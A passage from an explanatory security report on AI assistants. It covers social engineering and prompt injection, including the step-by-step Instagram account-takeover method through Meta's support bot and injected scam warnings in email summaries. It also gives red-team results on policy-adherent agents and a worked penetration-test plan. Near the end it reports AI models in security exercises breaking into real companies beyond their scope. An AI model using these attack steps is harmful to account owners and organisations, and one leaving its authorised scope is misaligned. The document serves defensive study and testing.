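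A stricter design uses two models. One receives the user's request and chooses the tools, while the other reads the untrusted material and has no tools. The separation works only if the first model never receives the second's output as free text, since that text could contain an injection. Ordinary code might, for example, accept only a date or an amount from the second model. Brodt and colleagues count this among the few defences that prevent an attack outright, but they rate it as hard to build and restrictive for users, because the two models cannot share a conversation freely.

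Removing tools and permissions remains the most dependable fix, and it needs no new kind of software. The organisation can also remove them task by task, following David C's rule about lowering privileges. While the assistant reads messages from strangers, the software would withhold the tools that send data out. It would restore them when the assistant works only with the company's own documents.

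Some tasks, such as answering customers' emails from their account records, require an assistant to combine access to private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. The developer can still use code to restrict each lookup to the customer who wrote and to send the reply only to the address on file. An injection could then make the assistant write something false or foolish to that customer, but could not make it send one customer's records to another. Where no such limit fits the task and the organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool.

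## Social engineering: deceiving the assistant, or people through it

Restricting an assistant's tools helps less when an attacker wants something the assistant is supposed to provide, such as a password reset, and lies only about their identity. This is social engineering, which means using a false story to get a person or an assistant to misuse their authority. Criminals have long used it on people. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security research on AI agents, cites a 2025 Verizon report in which social engineering was the second most common pattern of data breach, at 17%.

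### What it means to deceive a program

For security purposes, someone has deceived a program if it acts on a false statement as though it were true. A visitor deceives a web form in this sense by entering a false date of birth. A deceived person also believes the false statement, but security staff don't have to settle whether a language model believes anything.

A model's output can change with the wording of a request, the number of times a visitor repeats it and the earlier conversation, whereas a form treats the same entry the same way every time. Persuasion matters if rewording a request changes the result while the facts stay the same.

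In social engineering, unlike prompt injection, the assistant may do what its developer intended, as ServiceNow's agent did, but for the wrong person. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the assistant's action would be correct if the attacker's story were true. Resetting a password would be correct if the person in the chat really were the locked-out owner of the account. Obeying a sentence hidden in a product review would be wrong no matter who wrote the review.

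Researchers draw the line between prompt injection and social engineering in different places. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) presents 100 attack scripts for ten customer service situations, such as refunds and account recovery, and calls them direct prompt injection. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) treats social engineering as a separate problem, based on psychological principles such as authority and urgency. The label can affect which defense a developer chooses, since an injection filter may miss a lie about who owns an account.

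### Instagram's account recovery

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) said the assistant would help resolve account problems "from start to finish" and listed password resets among its tasks. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. These people could not prove who they were by logging in, so the assistant needed some other proof.

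At the end of May, a video on Telegram, a messaging service, showed how to take over someone else's Instagram account through the assistant. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) describes the video, as does a news report quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*. Together they give these steps:

1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the owner's home.
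2. The attacker requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which was the attacker's own.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker entered the code in the chat.
5. The assistant displayed a button for resetting the password, and the attacker chose a new one.

The code in the fourth step proved only that the attacker could read mail at an address the attacker had just supplied, although it looked like an identity check. If the assistant had sent the code to the address already on the account, the owner would have received it.

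Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the same gap. The system sent a password reset link to the address a person gave without checking that it matched the one on the account. The video shows a code rather than a link.

According to the letter, the attacker could log in with the new password only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video also said their method failed against accounts with this protection.

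### How many accounts, and for how long

Many of the attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. They also defaced well-known accounts, including that of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Reports also named the Obama White House's dormant account. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed that hack but disputed that it involved this method.

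The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later. The flaw may have been known earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a finding by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had discussed it since March.

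Meta counted only people who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. SecurityWeek points out that the true number could be smaller, because some of these people may have reset their own passwords.

That omission matters if Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for studying apps' code, is right. She says attackers took over a secondary account that did have two-factor authentication, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. Either the protection sometimes failed or the attackers got in another way, and public reports don't establish which.

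Meta says it disabled the tool on 31 May, removed the faulty code and cancelled every reset link the code had produced. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem, but the next day more users reported losing their accounts. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) describes a Telegram channel whose members said the method still worked and were advertising usernames for sale. TechCrunch cautions that it is hard to know whether all the takeovers used the same technique.

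Android Authority reports a more specific claim from Telegram that Meta had removed only the button that opened the support chat, and that scripts could still reach the endpoints behind it. If so, the fix would have stopped casual users but not anyone able to write a script. *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety"* (Koebler, 2026) reports that other channels had said on 1 June that the exploit no longer worked.

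The later reports do not show that the flaw survived, but Meta's letter does not address them. People who sell stolen accounts have a reason to seem able to steal more. Some owners may have noticed only on Tuesday that they had lost an account earlier, and others may have mistaken the password reset emails from Meta's clean-up for an attack.

### Whether anyone tricked the chatbot

In its letter, Meta states that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames "a bug in a separate code path". Many reports nevertheless describe hackers tricking a chatbot. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* does so while also quoting Meta's explanation.

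Schneier, a security specialist, writes that hackers were "convincing" Meta's chatbot. He thinks Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but that there are many others and they "cannot be blocked as a class". He concludes that language models are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. If he is right, Meta should stop using the assistant for it.

Android Authority agrees with Meta that the chatbot did not independently decide to hand over accounts, and blames the lack of safeguards in the recovery process around it. Willison (2026) thinks the attack hardly counts as prompt injection and criticises Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that allowed an account takeover in one attempt. On this reading, fixing the problem requires a proper check in the recovery system rather than a better model.

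The request supports the second reading. In the request quoted in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the attacker gave a username and a new address, promised to send the code and said thank you. The only lie in the chat was that the account belonged to the attacker, who did not invent an emergency, claim a position of authority or try to override the assistant's instructions. The VPN supported that lie, but the attacker used it to get past Instagram's automatic protections. An ordinary web form with the same missing check would also have sent the link, so persuasion probably played little part.

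Even so, Meta's wording favors the company, since a tool meant to return accounts to their owners gave them to strangers. In its letter, Meta does not specify where the tool ends and the separate code path begins, or whether the model was instructed to accept only registered addresses. If the model ignored such instructions, it failed as well, although the code should still have caught the error.

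The immediate repair is much the same under both readings. If ordinary code compares the address with the one on file before sending anything, no wording can redirect the link. Schneier's point about endless tactics applies to decisions left to the model, and with this check the model no longer decides where the link goes. Meta promises to fix the check before it relaunches the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

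People who have also lost their old email address are harder to help. Relinking a lost address was one of the assistant's jobs, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security. A strict comparison would reject all of these people, including the honest ones, so Meta has to accept some other proof to help them. It could ask for confirmation on a device the owner has used before, or send a warning to the old address and wait several days before making the change. Some owners can offer only their story, and Schneier's objection still applies to them.

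### Customers who argue with the rules

Attackers have more opportunity to persuade a model when it must apply a written policy, such as one on which tickets a customer may cancel. Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM Research tested this in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), using simulated airline and shop assistants that could change bookings and orders.

The dishonest customer was also software, with four parts. One identified the relevant rules, another invented a false premise to get around them, a third listed facts to withhold, and the last conducted the conversation. For example, a customer whose ticket could not be cancelled might claim to have bought insurance and not mention that they were cancelling only because their plans had changed.

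An attack counted as successful only if the assistant carried out the forbidden action. The researchers ran each of 20 airline tasks four times. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played both customer and assistant, the planned deception succeeded in 70% of attempts and emotional appeals in 50%. Simply asking, with no strategy, still succeeded in 42.5%.

The attack depended most on the false premise. Its success rate fell to 47% without the part that invented the premise, but only to 67.5% without the part that listed facts to hide, although the researchers describe such omissions as important. An assistant that at first rejected a false premise sometimes accepted it later in the conversation if the attacker persisted, but a firm refusal usually ended the attack.

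Another 30 tasks, set in a shop, tested the rule that the assistant must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action. The assistants had a tool for doing this. GPT-4o broke the rule in 2.5% of attempts, but Qwen2.5, the weakest of the five models, broke it in 32%. This rule may be easier for a model to follow because it has no exceptions to argue about. It is also easy to enforce in code, which could refuse every sensitive action until the authentication tool has confirmed the customer's identity.

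The researchers also tried to strengthen the airline assistants' instructions. Telling the model that the policy outranked the customer's messages did little. Repeating the relevant rules before every reply worked best, but an attacker given four attempts per task still succeeded on more than 80% of tasks. These attackers had an advantage because they had read the policy, and all five models are now old.

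*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and hid the policy from the simulated customer. The customer has a story written for one of 17 situations in an online shop, and changes tactics when the assistant refuses. It may claim urgency or say that another agent has already approved the request. In one situation, the customer wants money refunded to a new gift card and the card sent to an outside email address, without the required approval.

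The table shows how often the assistants failed, first against a customer who had the same aim but no prepared tactics, then against the customer with a story. In the last column, the customer with a story began with an honest, unrelated request.

| Assistant's model | No prepared tactics | Story and tactics | Story and tactics after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
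| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

"Failure" is broader here than in the IBM study, because an assistant also fails if it refuses the forbidden request but does not complete a legitimate one the customer makes afterwards. The percentages are therefore upper limits on how often the assistant granted the forbidden request.

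The last column is the most surprising, because the honest request gives the assistant no reason to grant the later one. For example, a customer might first name someone to collect an order, then ask the shop to reissue a gift card balance to a new email address. Conversation length does not seem to explain the result. Two of the models failed in 57% of conversations with the honest request and 40% of conversations of similar length without it. Repeating the policy just before the attack made almost no difference for the two models tested that way.

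Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the effect to trust and rapport. A simpler possible explanation is that granting a request is a more likely continuation of a conversation in which the assistant has already granted one.

The researchers also changed the customer's tone while keeping the facts and the policy the same. Commanding language raised Mistral Large 3's failure rate by about seven percentage points, but the effect differed between models.

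Two defences checked each proposed change before it took effect. One was ordinary code based on the policy, and the other was a second language model that read the whole conversation. The code reduced the average failure rate by about eight points and the model by about nine, leaving it near 30% in both cases. The code could compare a proposed change only with the database and earlier tool results, so it could miss violations that were evident only from the conversation. In the Instagram case, by contrast, the relevant fact was the registered email address, which code can look up.

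Refund requests are hard to screen because the same tool serves honest and dishonest customers, so the agent has to check the details against the policy to tell them apart. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes tests in which customer service agents received openly malicious requests. When the requests used no special attack technique, no agent complied in five of six categories, including disclosing personal data. Financial fraud was the exception. In that category, attacks designed to succeed worked 95% of the time against GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.

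An assistant can also refuse the forbidden action and still help the attacker. For example, if it reveals which security detail was wrong, the caller can correct that detail on the next call. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested eleven voice agents on simulated phone calls, with 33 calls for each situation. The agents passed all 33 calls in which the caller tried a "branch-manager bypass" and 29 in which the caller claimed that someone had already verified them. They passed only 13 when the caller probed for which security detail was wrong, and 11 when the caller probed for a name or address.

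### When the assistant passes on the lie

An attacker can also deceive the user through the assistant. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of an email from a stranger. The email contains white text on a white background, instructing the model to end its summary by warning that the employee's password has leaked and giving a phone number to call. If the model follows this instruction, the employee sees an urgent warning from their own mail assistant. If the employee calls, the attacker answers and asks for the password.

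This attack combines prompt injection with conventional fraud. The assistant needs no tools and only has to read the email, so removing its other permissions would not stop the attack. Blocking links would not stop it either, because a phone number is plain text.

The employee might trust the summary more than the email itself. Many people have learned to check a sender's address and look for suspicious links, but a summary may show neither. The summary also appears in a product the employer supplies, where a genuine security warning could plausibly appear. And people ask for summaries to avoid reading the original, so they may not compare the two. The experiments with manipulative customers do not measure how often these things would lead someone to call the number.

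Several attacks on other products partly resemble this one. Positive Security hid instructions in an invoice in the same way. In JFrog's demonstration, a developer could easily have mistaken the attacker's choice of software package for Claude's own advice. Costello also used an assistant to deceive people, with a forged request to ServiceNow's support staff.

Mail software can remove invisible text before the model receives the message, but an attacker could still put the instruction in visible text near the end of a long email, where someone who reads only the summary would miss it. The software can also display the sender's address beside every summary and mark messages from outside the organisation. Genuine security warnings should appear somewhere the assistant cannot write, and employees need to know where that is. Code could remove phone numbers from summaries of outsiders' messages,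 though it would sometimes remove a number the user wanted.

### Human help desks

Human support staff also fall for false stories, so an assistant's failures alone do not show that people would do better. The Next Web says a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing an Instagram user's email address, but gives no evidence. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support employees and as easy to trick, but he gave no figures.

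The available numbers are not enough to settle the question. Verizon's 17% is a share of breaches, so it does not measure how often staff resist a false story, and it covers far more than help desks. Neither Nakash and colleagues nor Hashemi Rad and colleagues had their simulated customers try to deceive human staff as a baseline.

Meta's earlier record also makes it hard to treat the old system as a safe alternative. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, 41 attorneys general wrote to the company about a dramatic increase in account takeovers and about users who struggled to get help. Before the assistant was introduced, thieves stole valuable usernames by phishing the owners, taking over their phone numbers or bribing insiders at telecom companies, according to TechCrunch.

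The clearest difference from a human help desk is scale. If Meta's total and dates are right, attackers took over as many as 460 Instagram accounts a day on average. To do that through a human help desk, they would have had to deceive or bribe many employees, any of whom might have become suspicious and told a colleague. An assistant with a missing check makes the same mistake for everyone who asks. But a company can switch off an assistant in a day, which is faster than retraining a help desk.

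Employees can still be useful as a second route to account recovery. Users who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about the problem. A trained employee could handle cases that fail the automatic check, such as an owner who no longer has the old email address. Attackers would then bring their most persuasive stories to that employee, so the recovery software should require the same proof of ownership whether the employee or the assistant requests the reset.

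## How assessors plan and carry out a test

A penetration test can find faults like Meta's missing check before criminals do. An assessor with one test account could have found it just by asking for a reset link to be sent to an address that was not on the account. Planning the test takes more care, because an assistant connects to systems with different owners, and a careless test can reach real customers' records.

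Suppose an insurer wants its assistant tested. The assistant has three tools, which let it read a policy, change a customer's contact address and open a ticket for the claims department. Customers use it through the website login and employees through the staff login. All three tools access the insurer's systems through one service account.

### Written permission

Assessors first get a signed document giving them permission to run the test, because in most countries the same actions without permission are a crime. It lists the systems they may test, the dates, the accounts they will use and anything they must not do, such as deleting records or contacting real customers. It also gives a phone number for each side, so that either can stop the test at once.

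The insurer can give permission to test only what it owns. If a vendor hosts the chat software, as with many website plugins, the vendor has to agree too. The company that runs the model also has to agree if the assessors want to attack the model service itself and not just send it chat messages.

### Scope has to follow the connections

LevelBlue's undated post *Rendezvous with a Chatbot* shows what happens when the scope covers only the application the client has in mind. Testers from the security team Trustwave SpiderLabs spent several days on a loan application website still under development and found only minor problems. Then they noticed a chat box, the same colour as the background, in a corner of the page.

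The chatbot could look things up in the lending system without a login. It asked only for a first name, a postcode and the last four digits of a US social security number, and it gave hints when an answer was wrong. It ran on a domain outside the agreed scope and exchanged data with another out-of-scope domain.

The testers told the client they would stop there, but the post describes further tests of the chatbot and does not say whether the client extended the scope. In these tests, the page opened a connection to the chatbot as soon as it loaded, before the visitor had given any details, using a token written into the page's source code. The server did not check which website had opened the connection. A malicious site could therefore listen in for up to an hour while a customer chatted, and the testers' own server received personal details this way. They stopped for good when the next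 step would have involved domains the client did not control.

If the assessors had kept strictly to the original scope, the client would have received a short list of minor problems and no warning about the chatbot. If they went on without permission, they took a legal risk and may have tested somebody else's server. Assessors can avoid both problems by pausing, finding out who owns the newly discovered system and getting a written extension of the scope from that owner.

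The insurer's assessors can avoid most of this by tracing the connections before they agree the scope. They open the chat in a browser, note every server it contacts, and ask the insurer what each tool connects to. They find six systems: the website, the vendor's chat server, the model provider, the policy database, the ticketing system and the service that texts one-time codes to customers. For each system, they write down the owner, whether the owner has agreed, and what the assessors may do there. The model provider has not agreed to an attack, so the assessors will send it only chat messages that its terms of use allow.

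The insurer also sets up a copy of the policy database filled with invented customer records. This protects real customers, but the copy's settings may differ from the live system's, so the assessors compare the service account's permissions in both.

### Who might attack, and what they can reach

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can do at the start and what they want. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) advises starting from what the organisation needs the system to preserve, in terms specific enough to test. For example, an assessor can test the rule that no contact address changes until the policyholder has confirmed the change on the registered phone, whereas "the assistant should be safe" is too vague.

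This rule matters to the insurer because it posts cheques to the contact address. Its threat model has four attackers:

- a stranger without an account
- a customer who wants to see or change another customer's policy
- a repair garage, whose damage reports the insurer stores with the policy
- someone who has taken over an employee's account

The assessors then map how a request reaches each tool. The insurer gives them the tools' code, which saves time. An outsider would have to work out the path from the chat and the public parts of the website. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) had the code for one of their tests at IBM Research. They write in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that it sped up their analysis, though they could have managed without it.

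The map shows whether each value a tool uses comes from the login or from the model. The tools for policies and addresses take the customer's ID from the login, but the ticket tool takes it from the model, so the assessors mark that tool for a closer look.

### Who may do what to whose record

The insurer creates test accounts for two customers, Ana and Ben, and one employee, Eva, who is handling Ana's claim. The assessors control the phone numbers and email addresses on all three accounts. They then ask the insurer to fill in a table of what each person is allowed to do.

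| Person asking | Ana's policy | Ben's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone not logged in | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ana | Read, change address, open ticket | Nothing |
| Ben | Nothing | Read, change address, open ticket |
| Eva | Read, open ticket | Nothing |

The entries have to come from the insurer's rules, not from what the assistant currently allows. Filling them in may show that nobody has decided whether employees are allowed to read the policies of customers they are not serving.

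Four kinds of person, two policies and three tools give 24 combinations, of which eight should succeed and 16 should fail. The assessors try all 24, because a broken tool that refuses everyone would look secure if they tried only the 16. They also try each combination with the same login on the insurer's ordinary customer or staff pages. If Ana can open a ticket on Ben's policy through the assistant but not on the customer page, the assistant's access controls are weaker than those of the system behind it.

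To make leaks easy to spot, the assessors put a harmless marker in each test policy. Ana's contains the phrase "copper kettle" and Ben's contains "blue heron". If "blue heron" appears in Ana's chat, the assistant has shown her Ben's policy, however it words the rest of the answer.

### Tests that follow from the table

To test identity checks, an assessor logs in as Ben, writes "I am Ana" and gives Ana's policy number and date of birth. The answer must not contain "copper kettle". The assessor then asks to change Ana's address and checks that the confirmation code goes to Ana's registered phone, even if the chat supplies another number. The assessor also gives some wrong details to see whether the assistant reveals which ones are wrong, as the lending chatbot did.

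To test session separation, two users, Ana and Ben, log in at the same time in different browsers. An assessor copies the identifier of Ana's conversation into a request that carries Ben's login, which the server should refuse. Next, Ana logs out and Ben logs in on the same browser and asks what the previous question was, to check whether the assistant reveals Ana's. If the browser stores the chat history, the assessor adds a marker to an old message and asks the assistant to repeat the conversation. The marker will appear in the answer if the server accepted the altered history.

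The assessors test tool permissions without the model. They send requests directly to the software that runs the tools, using Ana's login and Ben's policy number. If they went through the model, a refusal could hide the fact that the tool would have carried out the request, and the model might not refuse if the request were worded differently or the model were replaced next year. The direct requests confirm their suspicion that the ticket tool opens a ticket on Ben's policy when Ana's session supplies Ben's ID.

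Assessors also compare the service account's permissions with what the three tools need, which is to read policies, write to the address field and create tickets. If the account can also delete policies, the insurer should remove that permission even if no test has found a way to use it.

The assistant also reads text from people who are not in the chat. Customers type their own addresses, and garages write damage reports. The assessors plant an instruction in each of these places to open a ticket, with a different marker as the ticket's title. They then log in as Eva and ask which car Ana's policy covers. If a ticket appears, an outsider's text has caused an action under an employee's authority, and the ticket's title shows which text caused it.

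The assessors can check for cross-site scripting just as harmlessly. They enter a marker word in the address field, wrapped in HTML bold tags. If the chat window shows the word in bold, the browser is interpreting the assistant's answers as HTML, and the assessors can report the flaw without running any script.

### Reading the logs with the defenders

The assessors record the time, account, action and marker of every attempt. After the test, they go through these records with the insurer's security staff. For each attempt, they check whether the logs have an entry, whether the entry names the right person and whether anyone received an alarm.

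In the insurer's case, the assessors find that the assistant follows instructions placed in the address field, and they look up the resulting ticket. The ticketing system's log records only the service account. The chat log shows that Eva asked about a car at that moment, and the assistant's log shows that it then opened a ticket. None of the three logs contains the text in Ana's address, so an investigator would probably conclude that Eva had asked for the ticket.

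The insurer has to decide beforehand whether to tell its security staff about the test. The test can't show whether they would have noticed it if they already know, but if nobody knows, they may treat it as a real attack and shut down the website. A common compromise is to tell only one or two managers, who can step in before the response goes too far.

### The report and the retest

Allahbakhsh and colleagues list the minimum evidence for a finding, including the attacker's starting position, the route, the assistant's behaviour and the rule it broke. For the instruction in the address field, the insurer's assessors might write:

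- Attacker: a customer with an ordinary login
- Route: the second line of the contact address
- Behaviour: the assistant opened a ticket while answering an employee's unrelated question, in 6 of 20 attempts
- Rule broken: only requests from the employee may lead to actions in the employee's name
- Consequence: a customer could send the claims department false instructions that seem to come from a colleague
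- Repair: withhold the ticket tool while the assistant answers questions about a policy, and have the employee approve the text of each ticket

Allahbakhsh and colleagues also distinguish several outcomes so that assessors don't exaggerate their findings. If the assistant had repeated the marker in its answer but never opened a ticket, they would call it "behavioral susceptibility", since outside text influenced the assistant without breaking a rule. If the ticket had appeared only under one setting, the finding would be conditional. An assistant that misquotes a premium with no attacker involved has a quality problem that does not belong in a penetration test. The scheme is a proposal illustrated with an invented security assistant, and it has not yet been shown to be useful on a real system.

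After the insurer makes its repairs, the assessors repeat the tests that failed. They use new markers and new wording, in case someone has only added a filter for the old ones. They also repeat the eight combinations that should succeed, because a repair that stops Eva from opening any tickets would pass every security test. At the end they delete the planted text and close the test accounts. The insurer can keep the table and run the same tests after each update, since repairs sometimes stop working, as two of Microsoft's logging fixes did within weeks.

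### IBM's tests of two commercial products

Eykholt and colleagues tested two unnamed proprietary products in 2025. One was an assistant that helps developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. When a developer marks a bug report with a special tag, the assistant copies the project's code, looks for the fault and posts a suggested repair. It can also write the new code for a developer to approve. The testers had the assistant's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a copy running in an isolated environment.

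The assessors considered two attackers. A contributor can read a project and report bugs but can't change the code, and has to wait for someone else to apply the tag. An owner can change the code and apply the tag.

The other product was a platform where users build chatbots from ready-made tools and publish them. The attacker was an ordinary user of the platform. The testers excluded users who deliberately publish harmful chatbots, because that would not reveal a flaw in the platform. The paper does not state what access the testers had for this test.

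| Type of finding | Bug-fixing assistant | Chatbot-building platform |
|---|---|---|
| Response to harmful input | Often believed a false bug report over the code, and followed hidden instructions | Ran code that the model itself had identified as potentially unsafe |
| Running commands | Permitted commands could start forbidden ones | Users could run any code in the language Python |
| Isolation from other systems | Intruders could reach stored copies of other projects that used the assistant | No limits on outgoing connections, and internal certificates and addresses lay within reach |
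| Separation of sessions | None reported | Files from one session remained for later ones |

A contributor could exploit the bug-fixing assistant by inventing an error message. When the message did not match the code, the assistant often treated the message as correct and changed its own copy of the code to fit, which distorted the repair it recommended. It also gave detailed replies when an attack failed, and anyone could use it on their own project, so an attacker could practise there before trying a valuable target.

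The developers had relied on user approval, reasoning that an owner who tagged a bug report consented to everything the assistant then did. But GitHub shows people a formatted version of a report, while the assistant reads the raw text, which can contain instructions that the formatted version hides, so owners were approving reports they could not fully see. Approval is more useful when people give it later and can see the exact action, as with Eva's tickets.

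The developers had also restricted the assistant to a list of permitted commands, mostly taken from benchmark runs, and had banned certain options. Some permitted commands have little-known features that can start any other program. The software also skipped the list of banned commands once it found a match on the permitted list, so an attacker could attach a banned command to a permitted one. The testers used these gaps to take control of the container, the environment meant to isolate the assistant, and found that it did not isolate the assistant properly.

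The developers of the chatbot-building platform had set few limits because they expected users to add safeguards before deploying a chatbot. The platform's debugging page let users run their own tools without going through the model, so safety training in the model could not have prevented the misuse.

The monitoring did not flag the testers' activity, because it watched for suspicious outside addresses and the agents' actions came from trusted internal services. Developers had assumed that infrastructure safe enough for ordinary applications would be safe enough for agents. Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating any code that an agent runs as untrusted, limiting which outside servers it can contact, and logging the agent's intermediate steps, which the products did not always record.

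The team reviewed OpenClaw's February 2026 design to see whether agents had improved. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people reach through messaging apps and can run commands on their computers. Its developers had added many safeguards, including lists of who may write to it, containers for its tools and malware scans of add-ons. But the rules apply at several levels, and users can easily leave a gap by mistake because the order of precedence is hard to tell. By default, the main session also runs outside a container with the user's own permissions. An injected instruction could in theory make OpenClaw switch off its own safeguards.

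This review is weak evidence on whether agents in general have improved, because OpenClaw is a different kind of program from the two products and the team examined its design instead of repeating the tests. The paper also reports no retest of either product.

### What the guides and tools supply

Assessors can use published testing guides. NIST published SP 800-115, its general guide to security testing, in 2008, long before companies connected language models to customer databases. OWASP has since added an AI Testing Guide to its better-known list of risks.

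| Guide | What it supplies | Use in the insurer's test |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-115 | A process for planning, testing, analysing findings and recommending repairs | Permission, scope and report |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Test procedures for AI applications, models, infrastructure and data | Tests of the chat and of text from outsiders |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | Names and explanations of the main risks | A check that the plan has not left out a whole kind of risk |
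| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of attackers' techniques, arranged by purpose | The threat model, and common names for findings |

Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that existing guidance has no agreed standard for success when an attacker changes an assistant's behaviour without breaking into anything. The insurer's table fills much of that gap for access to connected systems. Only the insurer can decide that Eva may read Ana's policy but not Ben's, so no general guide could include that rule.

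Software can automate the repetitive work. Garak sends a model many prepared attack prompts and scores the answers. PyRIT, from Microsoft, can also run longer conversations in which one model writes the attacker's next message and another scores the reply. Spikee focuses on prompt injection. It combines the assessor's chosen instruction with many documents and wordings, sends each combination to the application and checks for signs of success, such as a marker in the answer.

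These tools are good at trying hundreds of wordings, which people find tedious. Their standard tests would have missed the fault in the ticket tool, because the message that triggers it is an ordinary request containing the wrong customer's number. An assessor would have to write that test and then check the ticketing system, since the chat alone can't prove that a ticket exists.

### AI agents as assessors

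AI agents can now do more of an assessor's work than just sending prepared prompts. CodeWall's agent reached the database behind McKinsey's Lilli within two hours, and the start-up Cathedral says its agents found paths into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

A test of OpenAI in July 2026 shows more clearly how people and models divide the work. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security company Hacktron AI carried it out. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), they report a chain of three steps:

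1. They uploaded a specially made image to OpenAI's public forum. An outdated image library on the forum's server mishandled it, which let them run their own code there.
2. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Through a flaw in OpenAI's login service, the researchers turned control of the forum into access to several employees' ChatGPT accounts.
3. An employee had connected GitHub to one of these accounts. The researchers had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, propose a harmless change in the company's private code, which proved their access without their having to read anything confidential.

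The whole chain took less than 72 hours. An employee's assistant account was the entry point to the code, and it could also have led to Slack or email, depending on what people had connected. Codex acted with the employee's own authority, so nobody had to deceive a model.

Claude Opus 4.8 found that the forum's image library lacked certain security fixes. It struggled to turn this into a reliable attack, but Claude Opus 5, released during the test, produced a working one within hours, according to 李, in *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* emphasises the model's role, whereas Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, objects that people chose the target, found the weak image upload and used the login flaw. On this evidence, the assessors were still human, though the model did the most laborious technical part.

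OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first report and later paid $6,500. It said the money was for the flaw in its own login service, and that testing the forum was "explicitly excluded" from its programme for rewarding such reports. The Hacktron researchers had taken over the employees' accounts only after filing that report, to demonstrate the impact. As with the lending chatbot, the serious attack began in the excluded forum. OpenAI may have had good reason to exclude the forum, since it ran on another company's software, but a real attacker would have ignored the exclusion. An organisation that rules out such a system can arrange a separate test with its owner, or have assessors start by assuming that someone has already broken into it.

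An agent can also go outside the scope of a test without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations during security exercises against fictional targets. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the models were mistakenly given internet access, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding with the outside company that set up the test environments. One model broke into a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took several hundred rows of live data. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that another model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets.

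The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover them until late July, when it reviewed its transcripts after OpenAI had disclosed similar break-ins. Until then, nobody had checked the existing transcripts for signs that a model had left the exercise.

If the insurer's assessors use an agent, they need safeguards beyond an instruction to stay within the written scope, because the model may ignore that instruction. They can run the agent on a network that blocks every address outside the scope, and give it only the logins for Ana, Ben and Eva. They can also give the test systems names that no real company uses, and have a person read the agent's log during the test.

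## What a test result shows

In the insurer's test, the planted instruction made the assistant open a ticket in 6 of 20 attempts. A model's response to the same input can vary, so assessors have to decide how many successful attempts count as a finding. The ticket tool is ordinary code, which handles the same request the same way each time, so one attempt was enough to prove its fault, and one clean retest is good evidence of a repair.

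*The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts two ways of scoring repeated attempts. One counts an attack as successful if at least one attempt works, and the other only if all of them do. With ten attempts, an attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of counting as successful under the first method and a 0.1% chance under the second. The first method suits the insurer, because a customer whose planted text fails can try again. One unauthorised ticket is therefore a finding, and the success rate helps to show how urgent the repair is. Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of that rate, since six successes are consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 54%.

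### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an attack that works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

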